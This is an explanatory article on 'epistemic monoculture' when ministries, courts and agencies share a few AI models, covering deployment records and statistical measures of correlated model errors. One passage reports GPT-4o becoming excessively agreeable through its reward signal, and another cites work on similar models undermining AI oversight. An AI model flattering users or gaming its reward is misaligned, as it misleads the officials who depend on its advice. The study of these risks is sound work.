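# Epistemic monoculture from AI models shared by public institutions, and the case for pluralistic alignment

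## The argument, and which models public bodies use

Epistemic monoculture is a state in which bodies that should judge separately rely on the same or very similar sources of reasoning. The term has come up in debates about government because ministries, regulators, courts, legislatures and auditors increasingly use language models to draft, summarise and analyse, and few companies make strong ones. A ministry proposes a rule, a legislature examines it, a court may review it, and an auditor later asks whether it worked. These checks are useful largely because the people at each stage may notice what the others missed. Critics worry that if all of them start from one model's account of the problem, they will share its errors and its choice of causes, sources and solutions. Two responses recur in the debate. One is pluralistic alignment, which means making AI systems represent or serve people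 with differing values and views. The other is to put the same question to several models separately and compare their answers.

### How a language model works and how it reaches an office

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible word, or fragment of a word, is to come next. To write an answer, the program selects a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same model can word its answer to the same question differently. Policy documents often use the wider term "foundation model". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023) defines it as AI designed to produce a wide variety of outputs, and gives GPT-3 and GPT-4 as examples, the OpenAI models that ran ChatGPT at the time.

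Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes very large amounts of text and repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment. After each prediction, the training software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct continuation more probable. Formally, training lowers the average value of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct continuation. At this stage the model continues text well but follows instructions poorly, and may respond to a question with a list of further questions. Post-training corrects this. Developers first train the model on sample instructions with good answers. Then people, or another model, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward function, which gives any answer a score. Further training makes the model more likely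 to produce answers with higher scores.

A badly chosen reward signal can make a model worse for all its users at once. In spring 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable, and every office using that version would have had the same flattering adviser. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that OpenAI attributed the change to its reward signal, in particular to the new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The post raises the worry that such an adviser would put the approval of the official using it ahead of sound advice.

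Two further layers shape what a user sees. A safety filter is any trained refusal, separate classifier or standing instruction that blocks or redirects certain answers. A system prompt is text that the developer, or the organisation running the model, places before the user's question, usually out of the user's sight. It changes the answers without retraining. Two ministries can get noticeably different answers from the same model if they give it different system prompts and background documents. In 2025 the Grok model, from Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, and prue lists a compromised system prompt among the possible causes. A government can also set purchasing terms for these layers, as the US rules on political neutrality do.

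Most officials never deal with a model's developer directly. Other software can send text to a model and receive its answer through an application programming interface, so one model can power a chat service, a word processor, a contractor's product and a tool that civil servants wrote themselves. In the British government's Humphrey suite, for example, the tools Consult, Lex and Parlex all ran on OpenAI's GPT models, according to a June 2025 Guardian report preserved in News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance*. Consult sorts responses to public consultations, Lex helps with legal research, and Parlex searches parliamentary debates. A fourth tool, the drafting assistant Redbox, used GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, from May 2026, also names GPT-4o as the model behind Consult,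 and warns that tools built in-house may rely on outside companies' models.

Supplier names can also mislead, because the supplier may not have developed the model. The Cabinet Office record for Assist, a tool for government communicators, lists four external suppliers, all contractors and none a known developer of language models. Counting the suppliers in such records would therefore not show how many different models public bodies use.

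### The five premises

The argument that shared models threaten independent judgement in government needs five claims:

1. Public bodies share a few models.
2. Those models answer alike, even when different companies make them.
3. Officials take the answers over into their own work.
4. The resulting sameness does harm.
5. Plural alignment or parallel models would reduce the sameness at an acceptable cost.

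Jonathan Aberman, a technology executive and founding dean of a business school, made much of this case for US agencies in a 2026 commentary for Federal News Network. He writes that generative AI pulls memos, options papers and briefings towards a statistical centre, producing proposals that are well structured, defensible and hard to tell apart. Officials are likely to accept the AI's framing, he argues, because agencies have lost many staff and accepting it is the easiest way for those who remain to do more work in less time. He thinks the damage would show up in pandemics, cyberattacks and other cases without a clear precedent. Aberman says the effect is already visible in how agencies' work looks and sounds, but he offers no measurements. His remedies also differ from those in the last premise: better training, adoption plans that vary with the role, and tracking whether staff are developing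 judgement or becoming dependent.

The 2025 forum post comes closer to setting out the full chain. In it, prue argues that a leading model requires vast computing power, large and often proprietary datasets and scarce specialists, which favours a small number of rich companies. Those companies use similar designs, overlapping internet data and converging training methods, so a flaw in one model could well appear in its competitors. The post illustrates this with a diplomatic standoff in which several governments' systems all misread minor military drills as preparation for war, and officials used to good advice do not question the assessment. The scenario, which prue calls "somewhat absurd and imperfect", shows how the failure could happen but not how likely it is. As a remedy, the post proposes a portfolio of large and specialised models and "ensemble governance", in which several different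 models inform an important decision.

The premises can fail separately. Public bodies could buy from ten companies and still receive much the same analysis, if the companies' models answer alike. Officials in every ministry could use the same model and stay independent in practice, if they used it only to tidy prose and did their own analysis. Someone could also accept that the sameness is real and think it mostly good, since citizens have a reasonable interest in two benefit offices reading a rule the same way.

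The more alike different companies' models are, the more reason there is to worry, but the less a government gains by running several of them side by side. The case for parallel models therefore depends on the models being similar enough to cause concern but different enough that using another supplier's model would help. That may well be true, but it needs separate evidence.

### What the deployment records show

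In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) has done much to make the same AI products available to all public bodies. Its OneGov programme negotiates prices for the whole government. In August 2025 it secured access to Claude for $1 for all three branches, so Congress and the courts had the same offer as the executive they check. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that, as that offer neared its end in October 2026, the GSA announced a 40 percent discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase, open to federal, state, local and tribal bodies. A parallel agreement with OpenAI gives agencies 50 percent off ChatGPT usage over 27 months. These discounts are fairly good evidence that the market is steering American public bodies towards a short list of products, although they don't establish how much agencies use them. The list can also change quickly. After a 2026 order removing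 Claude from US agencies, Anthropic sued the Defense Department in March over the label "supply chain risk". The International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* describes the dispute. By the autumn, the GSA was widening its Claude offer.

The GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform on which agencies can try AI models. It was free when it opened in August 2025, but agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*. Ryan Palmer, the GSA's architecture lead for AI, presents it as an alternative to scattered pilot projects in which agencies solve "the same problems over and over and over again in different ways". He is surely right that repeating procurement and security testing is wasteful. But anyone worried about monoculture will want to preserve some of the variety in how agencies solve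 problems, and a shared platform may reduce that variety along with the waste.

Sharing a platform does not mean sharing a model. Two agencies on one platform may choose models from different companies, and two agencies on separate platforms may both use GPT. Agencies on one platform do share its menu of models, any common filters and system prompts, and the default option. The default probably matters most, because a busy official has little reason to change it. The number of models a platform offers therefore does not show how varied their use is. If a platform offers two models and nine in ten officials use the same one, the chance that two officials drawn at random use the same model is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. With an even split, it would be 50 percent.

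A second supplier may not help with judgement either. As a precedent, prue cites the US Defense Department's policy, from the 1960s to the 1980s, that at least two plants must be able to make each critical electronic component. That policy protected supply by ensuring that a second plant could make the same part, but an agency seeking a second opinion needs a model that sometimes disagrees.

It is easier to establish how much AI the federal government uses than whose models it uses. Agencies documented around 700 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, according to a Brookings Institution fellow who summarises their own research in TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI*. The number of agencies reporting rose from 21 to 41 over the same two years. The fellow says changes in reporting rules explain only some of the growth. Five large agencies have accounted for more than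 half of all reported uses since the count began. In 2025 large agencies reported an average of 211 uses, midsize agencies 48 and small agencies five. By these figures, AI has spread very unevenly through the government, which fits poorly with Aberman's picture of a whole government that thinks alike. But the number of uses is a weak guide to influence, because a chat assistant for every employee may be counted as a single use and could shape more memos than a hundred narrow tools.

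British ministers and officials may use only the generative AI tools that their own department has approved, and the culture department permits Google Gemini for all official duties, according to a June 2026 parliamentary answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*. The science and technology department named Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, in an April answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Microsoft launched Copilot on OpenAI's models and later added Anthropic's, so the product's name does not identify which model wrote a given paragraph.

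Cambridge University's Bennett School (2025) claims that when a British department or health trust deploys AI, it increasingly does so through a single foreign vendor's platform. The two parliamentary answers are compatible with this claim if it means one vendor for each department, but count against it if it means one vendor for all of them. Only a shared vendor would by itself make the departments alike. Dependence on foreign companies is a separate complaint from uniformity, though British critics often raise the two together. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation that relies mainly on unnamed officials, reports that text from a language model has already entered an act of parliament, and objects that the underlying models all come from the United States or China. A government could depend on foreign companies and still get varied advice from them, or build one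 national model and have every department repeat its errors. Dependence does narrow the range of models in one respect. The Department for Work and Pensions told a member of parliament that it does not use any open-weight models (models whose weights the developer publishes, so that others can run them) from developers in China (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026), which leaves fewer models in use, whatever the security case for avoiding them.

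Australian federal bodies subscribe to at least six AI suites but rely mainly on one, Copilot. iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* reports the first rough count of federal subscriptions, which came from a senator's written question. The 67 bodies that had answered together held around 29,000 paid Copilot licences. By comparison, the Attorney-General's Department had 652 licences for a Google notebook product, and two agencies were running small trials of Claude.

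The Australian government's GovAI programme, by contrast, uses models from several companies. According to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), over 3,900 public servants have used its training environment, which runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a trial service gives agencies access to several models through a central connection. iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reports a further expansion. In New Zealand, the small Ministry for Regulation has approved Copilot, ChatGPT, Anthropic, Gemini and the diagram tool Napkin AI, according to its *OIA Response Approved AI tools use policies and risk assessments* (2025), though approval does not show which of them staff use.

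People outside government cannot find out much more about which models public bodies use, because the public records were not designed to show this. When a member of parliament asked in 2025 which language models the British public sector used, the minister replied that there were "a number" of them, both in-house and commercial, and referred to the records published under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Another minister referred to the same scheme in February 2026 when asked whether the science department kept a register of AI systems across government (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The scheme covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. A general assistant that officials use for memos may not meet either test, although the Cabinet Office did file a record for Assist.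 The Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces, according to a report based on a freedom of information request (Thomas, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, 2026).

Inventories elsewhere are also incomplete. New York State's omitted chatbots at at least seven county social services departments, and left out a state children's agency that had publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers, according to Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). Coverage is better in Australia, where 112 of 126 agencies have published a statement on their AI use, according to ANU Cybernetics' daily tracker, *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*. But the detail still stops at the names of products. APS AI Tracker's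 *Department of Social Services*, in a summary produced by Claude Sonnet 5, lists Copilot, a transcription service and "GovAI Multi-Model" among the department's tools, and "GovAI Multi-Model" could mean almost any model.

The ANU tracker also traces template language from one agency's statement to another's, and rates the health department's statement as having no bespoke wording. Civil servants were copying one another's documents long before language models existed, so similar prose across agencies is poor evidence that they share a model, and Aberman's visual test should be treated with caution.

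The available records suggest that public bodies largely use AI from the same few companies, but they don't establish that those bodies use the same models. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in all four countries, and Google and Microsoft in at least three. Showing that two offices share a model would require knowing which model and version each product uses and how much of each office's work goes through it, and governments seldom publish either. The argument therefore depends heavily on its next claim, that the few models in use give similar answers whichever company made them.

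## What epistemic monoculture is and how it is measured

Whether different companies' models answer alike depends on which similarities count. Two good models will both give the correct year for the last census, but that isn't a monoculture. Testing for a monoculture requires a definition that excludes this kind of agreement and a way to measure what remains.

### The definition and its near neighbours

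An earlier version of the idea, algorithmic monoculture, concerned decisions. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan defined it as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the definition to include similar systems, such as two screening tools that different firms trained on the same data. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use "polyculture" for the opposite arrangement, in which different decisions come from different algorithms.

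Research on science has extended the idea from decisions to ways of finding things out. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) borrow Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's distinction between a monoculture of knowers, in which researchers share a standpoint, and a monoculture of knowing, in which they share a way of working. Courts and ministries employ people with different training, so the main risk to government from a shared model would be a monoculture of knowing. Messeri and Crockett also warn of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they are considering every possibility while converging on the few that suit their tools.

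The definition of epistemic monoculture includes the words "should judge separately." Which bodies owe the public an independent view is a question of law and institutional design, and it cannot be settled by measuring a model. The definition also refers to "sources of reasoning," so identical conclusions are not enough to establish a monoculture. Nor are identical conclusions necessary, since a court and a ministry could start from the same flawed account of the facts and still disagree about what to do.

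Using the same software is weak evidence of monoculture, since officials may use it only to tidy prose. Monoculture is also different from shared bias. A bias is a tilt in one direction, and people who never consult each other can have the same one. Bommasani and colleagues point out that hiring managers at different companies rejected similar people long before screening software existed. Firms still varied somewhat, and they cite a study in which 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions. Conversely, a shared model might wrongly favour some claimants and wrongly refuse others, with no overall tilt, and two offices using it could still make the same mistakes about the same people.

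Outcome homogenisation is a pattern in results, in which the same person or case receives the same result from every decision-maker. Bommasani and colleagues, who introduced the term, concentrate on bad results, such as a job applicant whom every firm turns down. Their measure divides the observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share one would expect if the failures were independent:

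H = Pr(all *k* decision-makers fail the person) ÷ (failure rate 1 × failure rate 2 × … × failure rate *k*)

Suppose three offices each wrongly refuse 10 percent of claimants. If their mistakes were independent, all three would wrongly refuse the same claimant in 0.1 percent of cases. H is the actual rate divided by this expected rate, so if the actual rate is 2 percent, H is 20. An H of 1 would mean that shared mistakes are no more common than chance would produce. Homogenisation can arise without any algorithm, for example when every employer wants the same qualification. A monoculture also does not always produce homogenisation, because bodies that rely on the same source may have different powers and thresholds.

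People also confuse two kinds of sameness in text with epistemic monoculture. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) deals with falling variety in word choice, syntax and style across a population of writers, but two audit reports could read identically and still rest on separate investigations. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) describes a single model whose answers are less varied than its training data. That narrowing may well contribute to sameness between institutions, but different models can narrow their answers in different directions.

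### Framing, standing and democratic legitimacy

Much of the worry about government concerns judgements that can't be checked against a correct answer. One such judgement is framing, which means choosing what a problem is about, what caused it and which remedies officials consider. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, made this an explicit step in American rulemaking. It required agencies to identify the problem a new rule would address, including any failure of markets or public institutions behind it, and to assess alternatives to direct regulation. An agency that attributes homelessness to a housing shortage will list different alternatives from one that attributes it to untreated addiction, and both lists can be free of factual errors.

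The interpretation of a single word can also frame an issue. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a monoculture of interpretation, in which different models resolve ambiguous expressions the same way. It uses legal adjudication as an analogy. If a statute requires "reasonable" notice and every office's model interprets that as 30 days, other interpretations may never come before a judge.

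A source, speaker or option has standing when officials accept it as fit to appear in their reasoning. (Lawyers use the word more narrowly, for the right to bring a case.) The American fairness doctrine, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1969, was an official rule that gave contrasting viewpoints standing by requiring broadcasters to present them on matters of public importance. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) cites the doctrine and argues that such rules assume diverse knowledge already exists and only needs a channel to the public. On that view, requiring officials to hear both sides would help little if the same few models had already determined what the sides were.

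Democratic legitimacy is a public decision's claim to acceptance by the people it binds. When a British department consults the public on a proposal, that claim rests partly on objectors having had a hearing. The government's Consult tool therefore bears on legitimacy even if it sorts the responses accurately. Objectors may fairly ask whether any official weighed what they wrote, and an error rate doesn't show that. Measurements of models can inform a judgement about legitimacy, but they can't settle it.

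### Hard cases

Suppose two agencies use the same model, but one agency's system prompt asks for costs to business and the other's asks for risks to patients. Their memos would probably frame problems differently, but both would contain the factual mistakes that come from the model's weights. The evidence on this is indirect. Bommasani and colleagues expected systems built on one foundation model to fail in more similar ways, but found that this was not always so. Much depended on how they adapted the model. Linear probing, which trains a small new layer on top of an unchanged model, led to more homogeneous outcomes than retraining the model itself. A system prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, which suggests that agencies with different prompts would still share many failures. But these experiments did not test prompts, and they used CLIP and RoBERTa, which predate today's chat assistants.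 The two agencies should count as a monoculture for the tasks on which their answers are still wrong in the same cases, and identifying those tasks requires measurement.

The definition covers strongly similar sources as well as identical ones, so it includes two agencies whose different models make similar errors. An inventory of contracts would miss such cases. They are also hard to prove, because some questions would mislead almost any respondent, and models can fail on the same questions without having learned the same flaws.

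Ten benefit offices that apply one rule by design are not a monoculture, as long as the law requires them all to read it the same way. Hedden and Raghavan count greater consistency of this kind among the benefits that algorithms can realistically bring. But an office and the tribunal that hears its appeals are a monoculture if both rely on one model's reading of the rule. The tribunal should judge separately from the office, so the appeal loses some of its purpose. Ten offices that apply the rule identically would also be a monoculture if the law deliberately left them discretion to suit local conditions.

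A court and a ministry that rely on the same summary are a clear case of epistemic monoculture, whether or not AI wrote the summary, because both depend on its writer's choice of which facts to include. Fazelpour and colleagues describe how tools that become standard infrastructure can determine how to pose a question, which sources to consult and how to rank the results, without users knowing that anyone made a choice. The court would escape the monoculture if it read the underlying evidence itself, rather than just holding a copy, or if the parties read it and challenged what the summary left out.

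### Three measures of likeness

Two models can agree on a correct answer simply because both are right, so most measures concentrate on mistakes. The simplest measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both miss. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares this rate with random guessing among the wrong options. On HELM, a Stanford collection of test results, each question has three wrong options, so guessing would produce agreement one time in three. The average pair of models agreed 60 percent of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, most questions have ten options, and average agreement was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for guessing.

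This measure is easy to explain, but it ignores every question that at least one model got right. Two models that were both wrong on only ten questions in a thousand, and gave the same wrong answer each time, would score 100 percent. An office deciding whether to get a second opinion would also want to know how often both models are wrong.

Correlating models' errors works better when the models give scores than when they choose from fixed options. Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings, and rated 450 of these by hand. For each hand-rated pairing, they subtracted the human rating from the model's. These differences correlate if two models overrate the same candidates and underrate the same others. The method treats the human rating as correct, although the researchers acknowledge that judging a résumé is subjective. If the human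 raters were wrong about a candidate and two models were both right, the method would record a shared error.

Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts is the measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed. They start from the fact that very accurate models must agree a lot. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions. An older statistic, error consistency, allows for this by computing

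κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, expected agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). A score of 0 means no more agreement than independent models of that accuracy would show, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues saw two faults in error consistency. It counts any joint failure as agreement, so two models that were always wrong in different ways would score 1. It also ignores confidence. A model that gives two options 49 and 51 percent is almost the same as one that gives them 51 and 49, yet their top choices differ. The replacement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula but changes how observed and expected agreement are calculated. For each question, observed agreement is the probability that the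 two models would choose the same option if each sampled an answer from its own stated probabilities. For expected agreement, *p*₁ and *p*₂ become the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and the chance of a joint mistake counts only to the extent that the two would pick the same wrong option by chance.

A similar calculation can use the correlation between models' errors to estimate a panel's effective number of independent votes, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) does for a panel of nine models.

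### Measuring framing, where there is no right answer

None of these three measures can capture framing directly. Measuring agreement when both models are wrong requires an answer key. CAPA requires one to estimate accuracy, and it also requires a fixed list of options, whereas framing is largely about which options are listed. Correlation of errors comes closest, because a human rating can stand in for the truth, but then someone has to decide whose framing counts as correct. Goel and colleagues restricted their work to multiple-choice questions and left free text as an open problem.

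Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, use a method much better suited to measuring framing. They compare how prominent topics are in the answers of a base model, which has had only pretraining, and of the post-trained version that people use. For their main test, they wrote 64 differently worded prompts asking for the best or most promising solution to climate change. They put each prompt to 29 models, 50 times per model, which gave 92,800 short answers. GPT-5-mini extracted the key terms, and the researchers grouped these into 48 topics, partly by hand, with 89 percent accuracy on a manual check. For each topic, a statistical model estimates how much post-training changes the odds that an answer mentions it, allowing for differences between model families and between prompts. If post-training makes the same solutions less likely to appear in all eight families studied,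 users of different companies' models will see a similarly reduced range of solutions.

That is close to what "framing" means in a policy memo, and the researchers applied the same method to homelessness and poverty. Comparison with a base model shows what post-training removed, but it doesn't show what the right mix of topics is, and some solutions may deserve to be dropped. The groupings also involve judgement, and Wu and colleagues concede that choosing which attributes to measure in their own work is subjective. To study public bodies, a researcher would need to apply something like this method to real briefings and count the causes, remedies and sources each one mentions. The source counts would also give a rough measure of standing.

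### The dispute over null models

Every claim that models agree too much depends on an assumption about how much independent models would agree. Researchers call this assumption the null model, and a small change to it can alter the result considerably.

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. If accuracy alone determined how often they agree, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so they would agree on 68 percent. Now suppose that half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model gets 60 percent of the hard half right. Overall accuracy is still 80 percent. The models always agree on the easy half, and if they answer the hard half independently, they agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of it. Overall agreement is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 52 = 76 percent. An evaluator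 who expected 68 percent would report an error consistency of (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, even though the models answered the hard questions independently.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that this problem affects real data. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so the paper is partly a criticism of his own earlier method. The authors borrow a technique from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. In their version the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

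Pr(correct) = Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

where *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ sets how easy the question is, *a*ᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. They subtract these predicted probabilities from the actual results and look for correlation in what is left over.

The study used HELM, with 14,042 questions and 72 models, and the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 11,994 harder questions and 451 mostly open models. On both, accounting for question difficulty greatly reduced the apparent monoculture, and for some pairs of models a strong positive correlation became slightly negative. Taken alone, this would suggest that much of the reported similarity arose because some questions were harder than others.

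A second experiment makes that conclusion much less certain. Jo and colleagues began with only OpenAI's models on HELM, which presumably share much of their design and training, and found little correlation beyond noise. As they added other companies' models, correlation among the OpenAI models appeared. They saw the same pattern among 57 simpler models, 40 of them of one type, that they trained for ACSIncome, a task of predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. Testing similar models can hide a monoculture because evaluators infer each question's difficulty from the models' errors. If an evaluator tested ten copies of one model, all ten would pass or all ten would fail each question, so the evaluator would class every question as very easy or very hard and find no excess agreement.

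A more complex null model does not solve this. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement, and when they allowed for up to 64 kinds of ability, the leftover correlation shrank towards zero on both leaderboards. They consider the question of monoculture undecided for HELM. They do find some monoculture in the Hugging Face data, because the models form two clusters that match their developers and model families, and differences between types of question do not explain the split.

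Other researchers have tried to account for question difficulty and still find dependence. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain why more capable models make more similar mistakes, and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. That helps to defend the trend, but it doesn't establish how much similarity there is. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, account for both the difficulty of each question and how tempting each wrong answer is. A tempting wrong answer can make even independent models agree often. If 80 percent of mistaken models choose one wrong option and 10 percent choose each of two others, two independent models that both err will match 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66 percent of the time, roughly twice the rate for blind guessing. Even with these allowances, the researchers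 report statistically significant dependence among 18 models from six families.

This is fairly strong evidence that some models are more alike than the rest of the group. The method can't detect a fault common to the whole group, because Kuai and colleagues estimate how hard each question is and how tempting each wrong answer is from the other models' mistakes. If all 18 models had learned the same myth from the same websites, the method would count the myth as a tempting wrong answer.

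Which null model a government should use depends on what it wants to know. An auditor checking whether a second model will catch the first one's mistakes should look at how often both fail, whatever the cause. In the worked example, accuracy alone predicts that both models will be wrong on 4 percent of questions, but they are both wrong on 8 percent. The second model therefore misses twice as many of the first one's errors as the auditor would expect, even though the models are fully independent. Someone who wants to know whether shared training causes joint failures has to separate its effect from that of question difficulty, and having people answer the same questions would help. Jo and colleagues note that using a human baseline means choosing a particular group of people and deciding how varied they should be. For public institutions, an obvious choice is officials who do the same task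 without the model.

They advise evaluators first to justify their choice of models and questions, seeking variety in both, and to decide on theoretical grounds which kinds of agreement the null model may explain away. Evaluators should then repeat the analysis under every null model they consider reasonable. If the results differ, they should look for the reason, as the authors did when they traced the Hugging Face clusters to the models' makers.

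For free text, evaluators cannot yet complete even the first step with much confidence. Jo and colleagues suggest converting each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and testing whether those numbers are independent across models, but they say it is unclear what the test's null model should allow for. For example, two memos on homelessness will both mention housing, and nobody has established how much further overlap to expect from writers who worked separately.

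## Training data and the likeness of models from different companies

Competing companies train their language models on much of the same text, so their work is less independent than their rivalry suggests. Switching suppliers will not remove any similarities between models that come from that text.

### How shared text becomes a shared default

Most training text comes from the public web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, gives away archives of billions of web pages, and OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's first Llama models were trained largely on filtered versions of them. Companies also collect pages themselves, but their software reaches many of the same sites. The companies then remove spam and duplicates and favour pages that resemble edited prose, which probably makes their final selections more alike than the raw collections.

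Reference works carry more weight in training than their length suggests. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, it went through Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of its filtered web crawl. Statutes, judgments and agency reports are also attractive training data because they are well edited, easy to obtain and often free to reuse. A model that drafts a consultation paper has presumably learned the form from published ones, so a ministry may get drafts that repeat the habits of earlier ministries, whichever company supplies the model.

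Language narrows the sources further. More than 90% of GPT-3's training text was in English. If an Estonian official asks about a subject that Estonian writers have barely covered, a model has to rely on what people wrote elsewhere, mostly in English. A second company's model would probably rely on the same writing.

Text from earlier models is another shared source of training data. Web crawls collect AI-written pages unintentionally, and developers sometimes deliberately train a new model on an existing model's answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) lists such text and shared data pipelines among the possible reasons why different companies' models resemble one another, but tests neither explanation. Testing is difficult because companies keep the details of their training private.

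Pretraining turns the frequencies in all this text into probabilities. Suppose that, across a company's data, the words "the main cause of homelessness is" continue with housing costs 60 percent of the time, addiction 25 percent and mental illness 15 percent. Training lowers the average value of −log *p*, which for this phrase is

−(0.60 log *p*₁ + 0.25 log *p*₂ + 0.15 log *p*₃)

This sum is smallest when *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are exactly 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Any model that learns the phrase perfectly will have those probabilities, whoever built it.

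Turning probabilities into an answer can exaggerate the lead. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of words is. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results, so housing costs rises from 60 to 81 percent and mental illness falls from 15 to 5. Near zero, the model names housing costs every time. At that setting, a second company's model would give the same answer even if its data split 50, 30 and 20 percent, which is a less one-sided mix. Two officials who asked these models for the main cause would start from the same framing, and neither would see that a large minority of the sources gave another.

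Real models generalise from related text rather than looking phrases up in a table. The wording of a request changes which text is relevant, so a question phrased in terms of policing may bring out different causes than one phrased in terms of housing. But the example does show that a default framing reflects how often people wrote something, which may differ a good deal from how many people believe it or how good their evidence was. A group that publishes little will have little weight in every company's data. Post-training can then narrow the answers further.

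### Experiments with shared data and shared models

The first direct tests of this idea came before chat assistants were in general use. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues asked whether systems that share components fail the same people. They trained small predictive models on several sets of personal records, including 1,000 German credit contracts and American census data. On the census data, for example, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another whether the person had health insurance, and a third the person's income relative to the poverty line. The models learned either all from the same people's records or each from its own batch from the same source.

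Sharing the records generally increased the number of people whom every model got wrong, relative to the number expected by chance. This pattern appeared across three datasets and four types of model, with several exceptions. Error rates were nearly identical in the two versions, so an agency that checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. A check for racial bias would probably have missed it too, because the pattern was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups.

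The difference also shrank as the datasets grew. Two large batches from one source contain nearly the same patterns, so it matters less whether two models saw the same records. If this carries over to language models, which train on far more data, two companies could share no training documents and still build similar models, as long as both drew their data from the web.

Sharing a whole model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Systems based on CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, shared fewer failures than systems trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs alone, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the systems trained from scratch learned quirks of one small collection, and that CLIP's wider training protected against this.

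Their experiments on text make it hard to judge how alike models are by how much they share. One method of adapting a model left 99.92 percent of its weights unchanged and another changed all of them, yet the resulting systems shared failures to about the same degree. None of these systems wrote prose, but the results suggest that breadth of data matters as well as overlap. Two departments that each trained a small model on the same narrow archive might end up with more similar models than two that adapted the same broad model.

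### Whether a different supplier makes different mistakes

Kim and colleagues, cited in the previous section, also examined which pairs of models most often give the same wrong answer. On HELM, after the researchers controlled for accuracy, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer when both erred about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a much larger effect, with two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average estimated to agree about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared company (6.6) or a shared base architecture (7.6).

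An office that replaces one company's leading model with another's may therefore gain less variety than it expects. Switching to a weak model might add more variety, but it would be a poor choice because weak models make more errors.

Models with different company names can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

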